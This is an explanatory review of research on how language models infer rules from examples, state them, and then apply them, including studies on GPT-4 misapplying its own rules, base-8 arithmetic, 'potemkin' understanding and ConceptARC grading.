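# The gap between inferring a rule from examples and applying it faithfully in language models

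## What it means to infer, state and apply a rule

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Such models can pick up a task from a handful of examples. A user types in a few inputs, each with the right output, then adds a new input, and the model continues the pattern. If asked what the pattern is, the model will usually state a rule. Experiments since 2023 show that this rule often doesn't match how the model handles new cases. Some models state a correct rule and then get new cases wrong, while others get new cases right but give a false account of how they did it. This matters to anyone who teaches a model through worked cases (concrete situations, each with the decision somebody reached) and relies on the model to infer the principle and follow it.

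A toy problem keeps the parts separate. A teacher shows a model three lists of numbers, each with an output:

- [2, 9, 5] → 2
- [1, 4, 8, 3] → 1
- [3, 7, 6] → 3

Both "take the smallest item" and "take the first item" fit all three examples. They give different answers for the new list [6, 2, 9], where the smallest item is 2 and the first is 6. The intended rule is the one the maker of the examples had in mind. If the teacher meant "take the first item", that is the intended rule, but the three examples don't show which of the two was meant.

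### Rules, statements and interpreters

A rule is a function *f*: *X* → *Y* that fixes the correct output for every input, where *X* is the set of possible inputs (lists of numbers, in the toy problem) and *Y* is the set of possible outputs. The function exists whether or not anyone has put it into words. A hypothesis *h* is a piece of text that states a rule. Applying *h* requires an interpreter *I*, which turns the text into a function, so the answer for an input *x* is *I*(*h*)(*x*). This notation follows *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The interpreter can be an ordinary program, a parser that analyses strings according to a grammar, or a language model, including the one that wrote *h*.

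The interpreter is given only *h*, not the examples, so a vague statement fails even if its author had the right rule in mind. Two interpreters can also get different outputs from the same words. One that took "first" to mean "first in numerical order" would return 2 for [6, 2, 9]. It would be hard to tell whether the statement or the interpreter was at fault, because the statement looks fine and the interpretation is defensible.

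Rule induction is inferring a rule from a limited set of input-output examples. Rule application is producing the output that a given rule requires for a new input. In direct answering, a model goes straight from the three examples to an answer for [6, 2, 9] without first stating a rule. Articulation is stating in words the rule that describes one's own answers, so a model that always takes the smallest item articulates well if it states "take the smallest item", even if its answers are wrong. Consistency is the share of a model's answers that agree with the rule it states, whether or not that rule is correct.

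Suppose the teacher now tests a model on [6, 2, 9], [8, 5, 7] and [4, 9, 1]. The intended answers are 6, 8 and 4.

| Rule the model states | Its answers | Correct | Consistent with its statement | What succeeds | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the first item" | 6, 5, 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Rule induction | Rule application |
| "Take the smallest item" | 2, 5, 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Rule application, articulation | Induction of the intended rule |
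| "Take the smallest item", stated after answering directly | 6, 8, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Direct answering | Articulation |

A model can evidently score full marks for consistency and zero for correctness, or the reverse. The table doesn't show whether the model that answered 6, 8, 4 and then misdescribed its procedure had inferred the intended rule in a nonverbal form. Its three right answers are compatible with that, but also with another procedure that happens to give the same answers on these lists.

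### Two ways of counting right answers

Researchers usually test many rules, with several new inputs for each. Let *a* be the share of test items a model answers correctly for one rule. Raw accuracy is the average of *a* over all the rules. If every rule has the same number of items, this equals the share of all items answered correctly. Task accuracy is the share of rules for which the model answers every item correctly (*a* = 1).

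A model's accuracy on each item can be much higher than its chance of getting every item right. If a model applies a rule correctly 95% of the time, and each application is independent of the others, its chance of getting all ten test items right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per item the chance is about 90%, and at 80% it is about 11%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how many steps a model can complete without an error. With accuracy *p* per step, the chance of an error-free run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *s* = 0.5, that is 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per step makes the typical error-free run about five times as long.

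Independence is an assumption, though, and the gap between raw accuracy and task accuracy depends on it. With 100 rules and ten items per rule, a raw accuracy of 95% leaves 50 wrong answers. Task accuracy is 95% if those errors all fall on five rules, but 50% if they fall on 50 different rules. A model that completely misunderstands a few rules and applies the rest correctly would be expected to produce the first pattern. Scattered errors suggest either that the model applies rules unreliably or that it handles each item separately, without using a single rule.

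Sinha and colleagues also showed that errors within one long conversation are not independent. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with integers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total, so the task required no planning or recall. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best of these, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, and more mistakes caused a larger drop. Testing each item in a fresh prompt removes this source of dependence, but a misread rule will still spoil all ten items.

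The distinction persists in stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

### Where the examples go

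A model can learn from examples in two ways. With in-context learning, the examples are in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and the model's weights (the numbers inside it) do not change. With fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. Afterwards, the examples do not need to be in the prompt.

The two routes can lead to different kinds of generalisation. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) contrasts rule-based generalisation, which relies on the one feature that predicts the label, with exemplar-based generalisation, which relies on overall resemblance to earlier examples. Small transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) trained only on synthetic data generalised from prompt examples purely by resemblance. Pretrained language models generalised from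 them partly by rule, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. Correct answers to familiar-looking items are therefore weak evidence of which kind of generalisation a model is using.

Chain-of-thought is text in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to do this at length. Chain-of-thought can greatly improve a model's ability to carry out a procedure. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 without chain-of-thought could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100. Chain-of-thought also makes direct answering harder to distinguish from rule application, since a reasoning model given only examples may write down a rule, test it and apply it before it answers. A researcher who wants to measure direct answering has to prevent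 that, or at least read the steps.

### Why examples never settle the rule

The teacher's three lists fit two obvious rules. More lists would eliminate one of them, but no finite number of lists can narrow the possibilities to exactly one rule. For any finite set of examples, any new input and any possible output, some function matches all the examples and assigns that output to that input. The rule "Take the first item of a list with up to four items, and the smallest item of any longer list" fits the teacher's examples, and would still fit if the teacher added a thousand more short lists with the first item as the answer.

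The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* (2014) lays out. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*. Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it by pointing out that, for speakers who had "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words, "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. His own solution was entrenchment, meaning that people project "green" to unexamined cases because they have successfully based many past predictions on it, not because the evidence favours it.

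The rule a learner infers, then, depends partly on its existing biases. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, using sentences with two features that could each explain the label. If "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled X, the reason might be the human subject or the indoor location. Participants saw one labelled sentence from each class and then labelled a third. When the instruction left out the relevant feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected when the examples fit both rules. The exception was the task where the feature was negation. People scored 100% on it with nothing in the prompt pointing to negation, a tendency no model shared, perhaps because "not" stands out to human readers.

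When an instruction named the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and the best model of the time came close. More examples also helped, and over a run of twenty the strongest models did better than people. Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned base language models on a small number of deliberately ambiguous prompts, which made the models much better at identifying the intended feature on tasks they had not trained on. Fine-tuning on unambiguous prompts did not have that effect.

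The same ambiguity can go unnoticed in a training set. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, the rule "accept if the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal" always agreed with the rule "accept if the parentheses nest properly". Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which have equal counts but do not nest properly. Some models accepted nearly all of them and others rejected nearly all. The training data fitted both rules, so it could not have caused the difference. Model depth and the random starting point both affected which rule a model followed. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is supposed to favour simple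 solutions, pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting. This lends some support to Goodman's point that there is no neutral standard of simplicity.

Li and colleagues' second set of strings is an out-of-distribution test, one whose inputs differ systematically from those the model learned from. It uses inputs on which rival rules disagree, so a wrong answer suggests that the model inferred the wrong rule. Another kind of out-of-distribution test keeps the rule the same but makes it harder to apply. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) had models turn a school word problem into a formula such as (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d* and then use their own formula on a matching problem with new quantities. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then solved 181 of those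 191 with ordinary numbers but only 90 with much larger ones. The formula had not changed, so most of that drop seems to come from failing to apply it. An evaluator who scored only final answers could easily have concluded that the model never learned the rule.

### Acting in accord with a rule and following it

Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 with 12, 14, 16 acts in accord with the rule "add 2", meaning that the numbers are the ones the rule requires. Whether the person is following the rule depends on what produced the numbers, since someone who copied them from a neighbour would also act in accord with it.

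Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the puzzle of what following a rule consists in, and Saul Kripke sharpened it in 1982 with an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Suppose a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57 and now works out 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", a function that equals addition for numbers below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5. All the person's past sums fit both functions. A disposition to add does not settle which function the person meant, because dispositions are finite too and the sceptic can move the point of divergence beyond any number the person could handle. An instruction held in mind does not settle it either, because the instruction is also open to a deviant reading. In the notation above, *h* never fixes its own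 interpreter, and a second text explaining how to read *h* would also need an interpreter.

Li and colleagues found trained networks that behave somewhat like quus. A small cluster of their one-layer models classified ordinary strings almost perfectly, but on strings where the counting and nesting rules give different answers, they applied a crude test of whether the first symbol was an opening parenthesis.

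Barman and colleagues conclude that success on any finite set of tests cannot by itself establish that a model has acquired a rule. Taken strictly, this argument is too strong for experimental use, since it applies equally to people. They reply that a human speaker remains open to correction by a community, while a model under test faces a fixed list of judgements. That may be so, but experimenters can use a weaker standard and test whether the steps that led to an answer were the steps of the rule.

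Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit, with a carry, and told it to write out the state after every step. On 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, it got 90 sums right but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, the written steps do not lead to the answer, so the model presumably reached the sum some other way or made slips in its notes that did not affect the result. The written steps do not show which of these happened, but they do show that the 90 correct sums cannot all be counted as cases of following the procedure.

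## Models that propose the right rule and misapply it

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, infer rules from examples and write them down. They gave each rule to both an ordinary program and GPT-4 to apply. If the program gets new cases right and GPT-4 gets them wrong, GPT-4 has misapplied the rule, since both started from the same text. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its scores are outdated, but the comparison is still a clear way to detect when a model misapplies its own correct rule.

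### The puzzles and the refinement loop

The puzzles came from four datasets:

- ACRE has 100 puzzles about a machine whose light turns on when certain objects, known as Blickets, are present. Six examples each give a list of objects and the state of the light. GPT-4 labels every object "on", "off" or "undetermined", and a short program uses the labels to predict the light for four new lists.
- MiniSCAN has 100 puzzles about translating invented words into colour names. GPT-4 sees 14 translations and writes a small grammar. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means "repeat the preceding phrase three times", then "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. A parser applies the grammar to ten new commands.
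- List Functions has 250 puzzles in which a hidden operation turns one list of numbers into another, with eight examples and eight tests. GPT-4 writes the rule in English and then translates it into the programming language Python, and a computer runs the result.
- MiniARC has 130 puzzles on five-by-five grids of coloured cells, with three examples and three tests. The hidden rule might move a shape or swap two colours. Here too, GPT-4 translates its English rule into Python.

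Qiu and colleagues did not settle for GPT-4's first attempt. They used a loop called iterative hypothesis refinement, in which GPT-4 proposes *N* candidate rules and the program tries each one on the *k* examples that GPT-4 has already seen. Each rule *h* gets the score

*s*(*h*) = (1/*k*) · Σᵢ 1[*I*(*h*)(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

where the sum runs over the *k* examples, and 1[…] equals 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is simply the share of the shown examples that the rule gets right. The loop keeps the best rule. If that rule misses an example, GPT-4 sees the input, the expected output and the output that the rule produced, and proposes *N* new rules. The loop ends when a rule fits every example, or after *T* rounds.

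One List Functions example turns [9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3] into [7, 1, 8]. If GPT-4 proposes "remove the first element", the program returns [7, 1, 8, 2, 3], and GPT-4 gets the mismatch as feedback. The rule "remove the first element and the last two" would produce the correct output.

The loop worked well on MiniSCAN. With a single unrefined grammar per puzzle, the parser got all ten test commands right in 46% of puzzles. With up to three rounds and one grammar per round, that rose to 95%. Five grammars per round did worse, at 85%. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the score measures only how well a grammar matches examples GPT-4 has already seen.

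### Bad examples and patched rules

The scoring formula may also explain why a wrong example can do so much damage. Qiu and colleagues corrupted some of the eight List Functions examples by changing one or two numbers in the output. With one corrupted example, the true rule can score only 7/8, so the loop rejects that rule and prompts the model for another.

GPT-4 did substantially worse in the full refinement loop with even one bad example. Warning it that some examples might be noisy helped but didn't restore its performance. One bad example also cut task accuracy from 35.6% to 15.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 36.0% to 13.2% for Claude 2. When GPT-4 wrote one rule without revising it, the same corruption lowered its accuracy only from 42.4% to 38.8%, although corrupting half the examples lowered it to 12.4%. Refinement itself probably does some of the harm by pushing the model to explain an error.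 Comparing different models can't prove this, however, and a corrupted example may also leave a puzzle with no clear answer.

GPT-4 tended to revise a rule by adding an exception instead of starting again. In one puzzle it began with "Remove the value 2 from the input list". After feedback, it changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contains a 6, and otherwise removing 2. Adding an exception like this raises the score on the shown examples, but it can't correct a rule that was wrong from the start.

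Some of GPT-4's rules for MiniARC were piecemeal in the same way. In one puzzle, a yellow shape falls as in the game Tetris, and any row it completes disappears. A human participant described the rule in roughly those terms, while GPT-4 wrote a list of conditions about the value of each cell, its neighbours and whether it was in the last row. When Qiu and colleagues added hints about movement, colour and geometry to the prompt, GPT-4's rules became easier to read but no more accurate.

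### When GPT-4 applies its own rules

The table gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy, in percent. The last two columns use the same rules, which came from up to three rounds of five candidates each.

| Dataset | Direct answering | Program applies GPT-4's rules | GPT-4 applies its own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
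| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

GPT-4 did worse than the program on every dataset. In the best-known result, on MiniSCAN, a parser using grammars written by GPT-4 solved 85 of the 100 puzzles completely, but GPT-4 solved none when it applied the same grammars itself.

The drop in GPT-4's raw accuracy, from 93.3% to 67.6%, is a better measure of the problem than the zero. A model that gets 67.6% of commands right, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 2% of the time. The 100 puzzles also reuse one published set of examples with new invented words, so a single type of command that GPT-4 always got wrong would be enough to produce a zero. On the other three datasets, its raw accuracy dropped by five to eight points. The other two models' raw accuracy on MiniSCAN fell further than GPT-4's,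 from 29.3% to 3.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 41.2% to 4.0% for Claude 2.

GPT-4 still solved more ACRE and List Functions puzzles by applying its own rules than by answering directly. MiniARC was the exception, and most of the rules GPT-4 proposed there were bad.

### Whether a program is a fair standard

It may be unfair to expect a language model to match a parser, which never loses track of its position in a command. Qiu and colleagues largely accept this and did not expect GPT-4 to equal a program, but they considered a fall from over 80% to almost zero too large to dismiss. Their reply relies on the figure that exaggerates the gap, but GPT-4 still got about one command in three wrong with grammars that were nearly always sufficient. That is a lot of errors for a model applying a rule it has just written.

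The way GPT-4 was prompted may also have lowered its accuracy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how that capacity shows up under constraints such as the format of a prompt. The MiniSCAN grammars contain placeholder symbols and numerical priorities, which are much better suited to a parser than a reader, and the prompt asked for the output immediately. Qiu and colleagues did try two alternatives. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step left MiniSCAN raw accuracy at 65.5% and cut ACRE task accuracy from 47% to 25%. Taking a majority vote over five answers made almost no difference.

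The loop also kept whichever rules worked best for the program, and GPT-4 might have done better with rules chosen to suit itself. Qiu and colleagues ran a version in which GPT-4 was the interpreter throughout, testing and revising rules by applying them itself. Its task accuracy on List Functions was 52%, about the same as before. On MiniSCAN its task accuracy was 0% again, and its raw accuracy was only 46.3%.

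Another concern is that, on the two datasets that involve Python, GPT-4 might correct a bad rule while translating it into code. The program would then seem to apply the rule more faithfully when it was actually applying a better rule. Qiu and colleagues read the programs and found that they often represented the English rules faithfully. They also had GPT-4 write its rules directly in Python, which leaves no English rule to correct. Task accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.6% on List Functions and fell from 14.6% to 13.8% on MiniARC. If translation had been fixing many rules, accuracy should have dropped more than that, unless GPT-4 also finds better rules when it writes in code. This problem doesn't arise on MiniSCAN, where the gap is largest, because the parser reads GPT-4's grammar as written.

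### Adding in base 8

In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with arithmetic. In one prompt, they asked a model to add two numbers in an unknown base and gave the example 76 + 76 = 174. In base 10, 76 + 76 would be 152.

The example makes sense in base 8, which has only the digits 0 to 7 and carries at eight instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 6 + 6 is twelve, or one eight and four left over, so the column has a 4 and carries a 1. In the next column, 7 + 7 + 1 is fifteen, or one eight and seven left over, so the column has a 7 and carries another 1. The result is 174.

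The single example 76 + 76 = 174 is enough to identify the base, if the rule is addition in some base. In base *b*, "76" means 7*b* + 6 and "174" means *b*² + 7*b* + 4. Setting 2(7*b* + 6) equal to *b*² + 7*b* + 4 gives *b*² − 7*b* − 8 = 0, or (*b* − 8)(*b* + 1) = 0, and the only positive solution is 8. A model that has worked this out should answer 71 to the new problem 36 + 33, whereas adding in decimal gives 69.

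In the method that Cheng and colleagues call SolverLearner, the model never does the new sum. It sees the examples and writes a Python function that takes two numbers and returns their sum, and a code interpreter runs that function on the test problems. Cheng and colleagues compared this with direct answering, and with a condition in which they told the model the base and asked for the sum. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent:

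| Base | Direct answering from eight examples | Base stated, GPT-4 does the sum | GPT-4 writes a function from eight examples, Python runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.5 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 9 | 26.8 | 69.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 11 | 26.4 | 55.1 | 100 |
| 16 | 43.1 | 81.9 | 100 |

GPT-4 could infer the base from examples and write a correct procedure for it every time, yet it got 40% of base-8 sums wrong when the base was known and it had to do the addition itself. The model wrote the rule directly as code, so translating the rule into code can't have corrected it.

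Applying rules is not always harder for language models than inferring them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is harder, but their own results include exceptions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet got 71% of base-8 sums right when told the base, but the function it wrote from examples scored zero in bases 8 and 9. When the task was to identify the subject, verb and object in sentences with unusual word order, GPT-4 scored 100% in every condition but one, so there was almost no gap. Cheng and colleagues also chose puzzles that only one function within a narrow range could fit, and they acknowledge that a wider search would be much harder. In the arithmetic task, the model has little to infer except the base.

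Their spatial task, which involves giving the coordinates of objects in a room, is even weaker evidence. GPT-4 scored only 11.9% when the prompt stated the directions without examples, even with north, south, east and west in their usual places. With eight examples added, it scored 100%. This is probably because the prompt didn't specify where along the east wall an object "to the east" should go, while the examples show that it belongs at the midpoint. Even a model that applied rules perfectly would have failed with an instruction that vague.

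### Errors that accumulate

Models may misapply a rule because applying it often takes many sequential steps, and one mistake can make the result wrong. The MiniSCAN gap fits this explanation because the grammar is recursive, so the output of one rule becomes the input of another. ACRE only requires checking whether a list contains certain objects, and its drop in raw accuracy was the smallest of the four tasks.

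Experiments that supply a complete procedure give more direct evidence, because the model has no rule to find. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models two starting numbers and a list of operations, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Some large recent models, including Kimi-K2.5, lost more than 55 percentage points. Average accuracy fell by another 24 points when steps could refer to results from up to seven steps back, instead of just the most recent ones. Models almost never corrected a wrong answer once they had given it.

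A constant chance of error at each step doesn't fit these averages. An accuracy of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate models would complete almost no 95-step procedures, yet they completed 20% of them. Averaging strong models with weak ones flattens the curve, which explains some of the mismatch. Many failures also had little to do with arithmetic, because models stopped early, left out steps or never gave an answer. Panda and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause of the decline.

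In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, earlier mistakes led to further ones. Models were much better at looking up a number, or at adding numbers, than at doing both in sequence. Even when all earlier turns were correct, they did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Larger models were no less susceptible to earlier errors, but reasoning models were largely unaffected. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes failures on long puzzles to compounding errors, even when the prompt supplies the strategy, and argues that larger models are better at single steps but still have this problem.

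Writing out the steps didn't help GPT-4 apply its own rules. It should have helped if the only difficulty were carrying out several steps at once, so accumulated error is probably not the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have understood its rules, in which case reasoning from them could make its performance worse. The written steps may also have contained errors.

### The pull of familiar patterns

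The other proposed cause is that a model switches from the stated rule to a procedure that was more common in its training data. Similarly, someone who has done thousands of decimal sums may carry at ten out of habit, even after agreeing to work in base 8.

The best evidence comes from a small experiment in which Cheng and colleagues gave a Python interpreter and GPT-3.5 the same code to run on the same sums. Python got every sum right. GPT-3.5 scored 93.4% in base 10, 64.0% in base 16, 39.8% in base 8, 19.6% in base 9 and 15.2% in base 11. Accumulated error can't easily explain this order. Decimal sums may need fewer steps because they require no conversion between bases, but the other four bases should need about the same number. Among those four, GPT-3.5 scored higher in bases 16 and 8, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses.

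The order varies by model. GPT-4 did better in base 9 than in base 8 when told the base. Cheng and colleagues also report how often the models were wrong, but not their wrong answers. If the errors come from a habit of adding in decimal, many of the wrong answers in base 8 should be decimal sums, such as 152 for 76 + 76. Counting those would test this explanation much more directly.

Familiarity affects finding rules as well as applying them. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names in MiniSCAN with additional invented words, the share of puzzles that the parser could solve with GPT-4's first grammar fell from 46% to 38%, although the underlying grammar was the same. GPT-3.5 wrote perfect functions for bases 10 and 16, but its function for base 11 was right only 9.5% of the time. A model that fails in an unfamiliar setting may therefore have misapplied a good rule or inferred a bad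 one, and telling which requires running its rule through a separate interpreter.

The two causes can also work together. Each carry in a base-8 sum is another chance for the model to fall back on decimal arithmetic out of habit, so longer sums would go wrong more often even if habit caused every error.

### Definitions that models recall

GPT-4 had to find the rule in the grammar and function experiments, but a model can also misuse a rule it recalls from training, such as the definition of a haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but were much less reliable when they had to use the concepts. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third,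 but then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a "potemkin", after the sham villages of the legend. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person would answer correctly only if they had the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation. In the main experiment, the keystone is a request to define the concept, on the assumption that a person who can define a haiku, for example, knows what one is.

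The potemkin rate is the share of questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues report three:

| Use of the concept | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an example fits | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Producing an example under constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

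The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers. A model could get half the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the doubling makes a rate of 1 mean pure guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this inflates the numbers. The doubling does make the table easy to misread, and the post itself misreads it by halving all three rates. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first, so the post understates how often models fail at producing and editing examples.

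The post's other criticisms are stronger. People memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument depends on how people misunderstand concepts, but they did not give their questions to a human comparison group. They answer that the failures include mistakes no person who understood the concept would make. They print examples, but selected examples can't show how often models make such mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet either.

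Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. In game theory, a model might have to produce a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing). Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory item of this type, with one attempt per concept. Gemini 2.0 failed only 18% of the time when asked to write an example of a psychological bias. This looks more like difficulty satisfying several constraints at once than a general inability to use definitions. For the judging task in psychology, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists on whether a Reddit post showed a given bias, and two people with the same definition could easily disagree about that.

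Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a definition alone is too weak a keystone. In a further analysis, they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions about it correctly. The published text of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* gives a score of 0.19 when the keystone is just the definition, and 0.40 when the model must also have judged four examples correctly. They call the improvement modest, but requiring ten correct answers out of ten is strict. If errors were independent, a model that got 91% of questions right would score about 0.40.

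In a separate test that doesn't need expert labels, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a fresh query whether the output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, so it can't simply have had a consistent but unusual idea of each concept. The reasoning model o3-mini contradicted itself in under 2% of cases. Loo and colleagues also found that the rules models state are highly consistent with the answers they give.

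Yet o3-mini did badly on another automated test, in which a model writes new questions about a concept, answers them and grades its own answers. It made the wrong judgement about 33% of the time. The LessWrong post notes the same mismatch in reasoning models generally and doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is the way the test is scored. The test also has the model slip a subtle error into some answers and then grade those. If the model fails to introduce a real error and then correctly marks the answer as right, the test counts that as a misunderstanding of the concept.

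## Which step fails, finding the rule or carrying it out

A wrong answer can come from inferring the wrong rule or from misapplying the right one, and a wrong rule can still produce a right answer if it agrees with the right rule on that input. For a model that states a rule and then answers, the chance of a right answer is therefore

P(right answer) = P(right rule) × P(right answer given right rule) + P(wrong rule) × P(right answer given wrong rule)

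or, in shorter notation, *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *w*. Here *r* is how often the model finds the right rule, *c* is how often it answers correctly when it has that rule, and *w* is how often it answers correctly when it doesn't.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model finds the right rule, how often it answers correctly when it does, or how often it answers correctly when it doesn't. One model might find the right rule 60% of the time and answer correctly in 90% of those cases and 20% of the rest. Another might find the right rule 90% of the time and answer correctly in 65% of those cases and 35% of the rest. Both score 62%, although the first mostly has trouble finding rules and the second has trouble applying them.

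Researchers can measure *r* by grading the rules a model states or by running those rules through a program, as Qiu and colleagues did with GPT-4. They can estimate *c* by giving a model the correct rule and asking for answers. This estimate can be too low because the test includes puzzles whose rules the model would never have found, and those rules may be harder to apply. It can also be too high because an experimenter's wording is usually clearer than the model's own. To measure *w*, researchers have to grade both the rule and the answer for the same puzzle.

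### Grading the rule and the answer together

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. The researchers tested three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the models every puzzle both as text, with a digit for each colour, and as images. The models had to return a rule in words and a finished grid, and the grid counted as correct only if every cell was right.

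The researchers then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended (it fits all the examples but relies on something other than the intended idea) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples). In one puzzle, the intended rule removes the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. The digits were arbitrary, so although this rule fitted every example, it gave the wrong grid for the new case. Some of these judgements are debatable. When four graders classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

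With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid: 40.0% against 29.2% for o3, 14.4% against 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini. It would be easy to conclude that o3 misapplied a good rule in about 11% of puzzles, but subtracting one total from the other doesn't give that figure. The difference is

P(right rule) − P(right answer) = P(right rule, wrong answer) − P(wrong rule, right answer)

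so correct grids that came from wrong rules hide some of the failures. The appendix to the study breaks the results down far enough to recover the actual counts. With images, o3 stated the intended rule in 192 puzzles and still got the grid wrong in 94 of them, a failure rate of 49%. It also got 42 grids right without the intended rule. The difference between 94 and 42 is 52 puzzles, or 10.8% of 480.

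The table gives the terms of the formula for each model, calculated from the same appendix. "Any other rule" includes the few rules that were too unclear to classify.

| Model and format | Intended rule (*r*) | Right grid, given the intended rule (*c*) | Right grid, given any other rule (*w*) | Right grid overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 57% | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 46% | 95% | 31% | 60% |
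| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 58% | 77% | 25% | 55% |
| o3, images | 40% | 51% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 14% | 28% | 3% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 24% | 19% | 2% | 6% |

With text, o3 and Gemini almost always carried out the intended rule correctly once they had stated it. Only 11 of o3's 117 wrong grids came with the intended rule, while 103 came with an unintended or incorrect one. Claude did worse, partly because of formatting. Accepting grids in the wrong format would have raised its overall score from 55.0% to 59.2%, or about 20 grids, so formatting could explain up to 20 of its 64 failures with the intended rule.

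Even with images, most wrong grids came with a wrong rule (218 of 340 for o3). The image results are good evidence that models often fail to apply rules they have found, but they still failed more often to find the rule.

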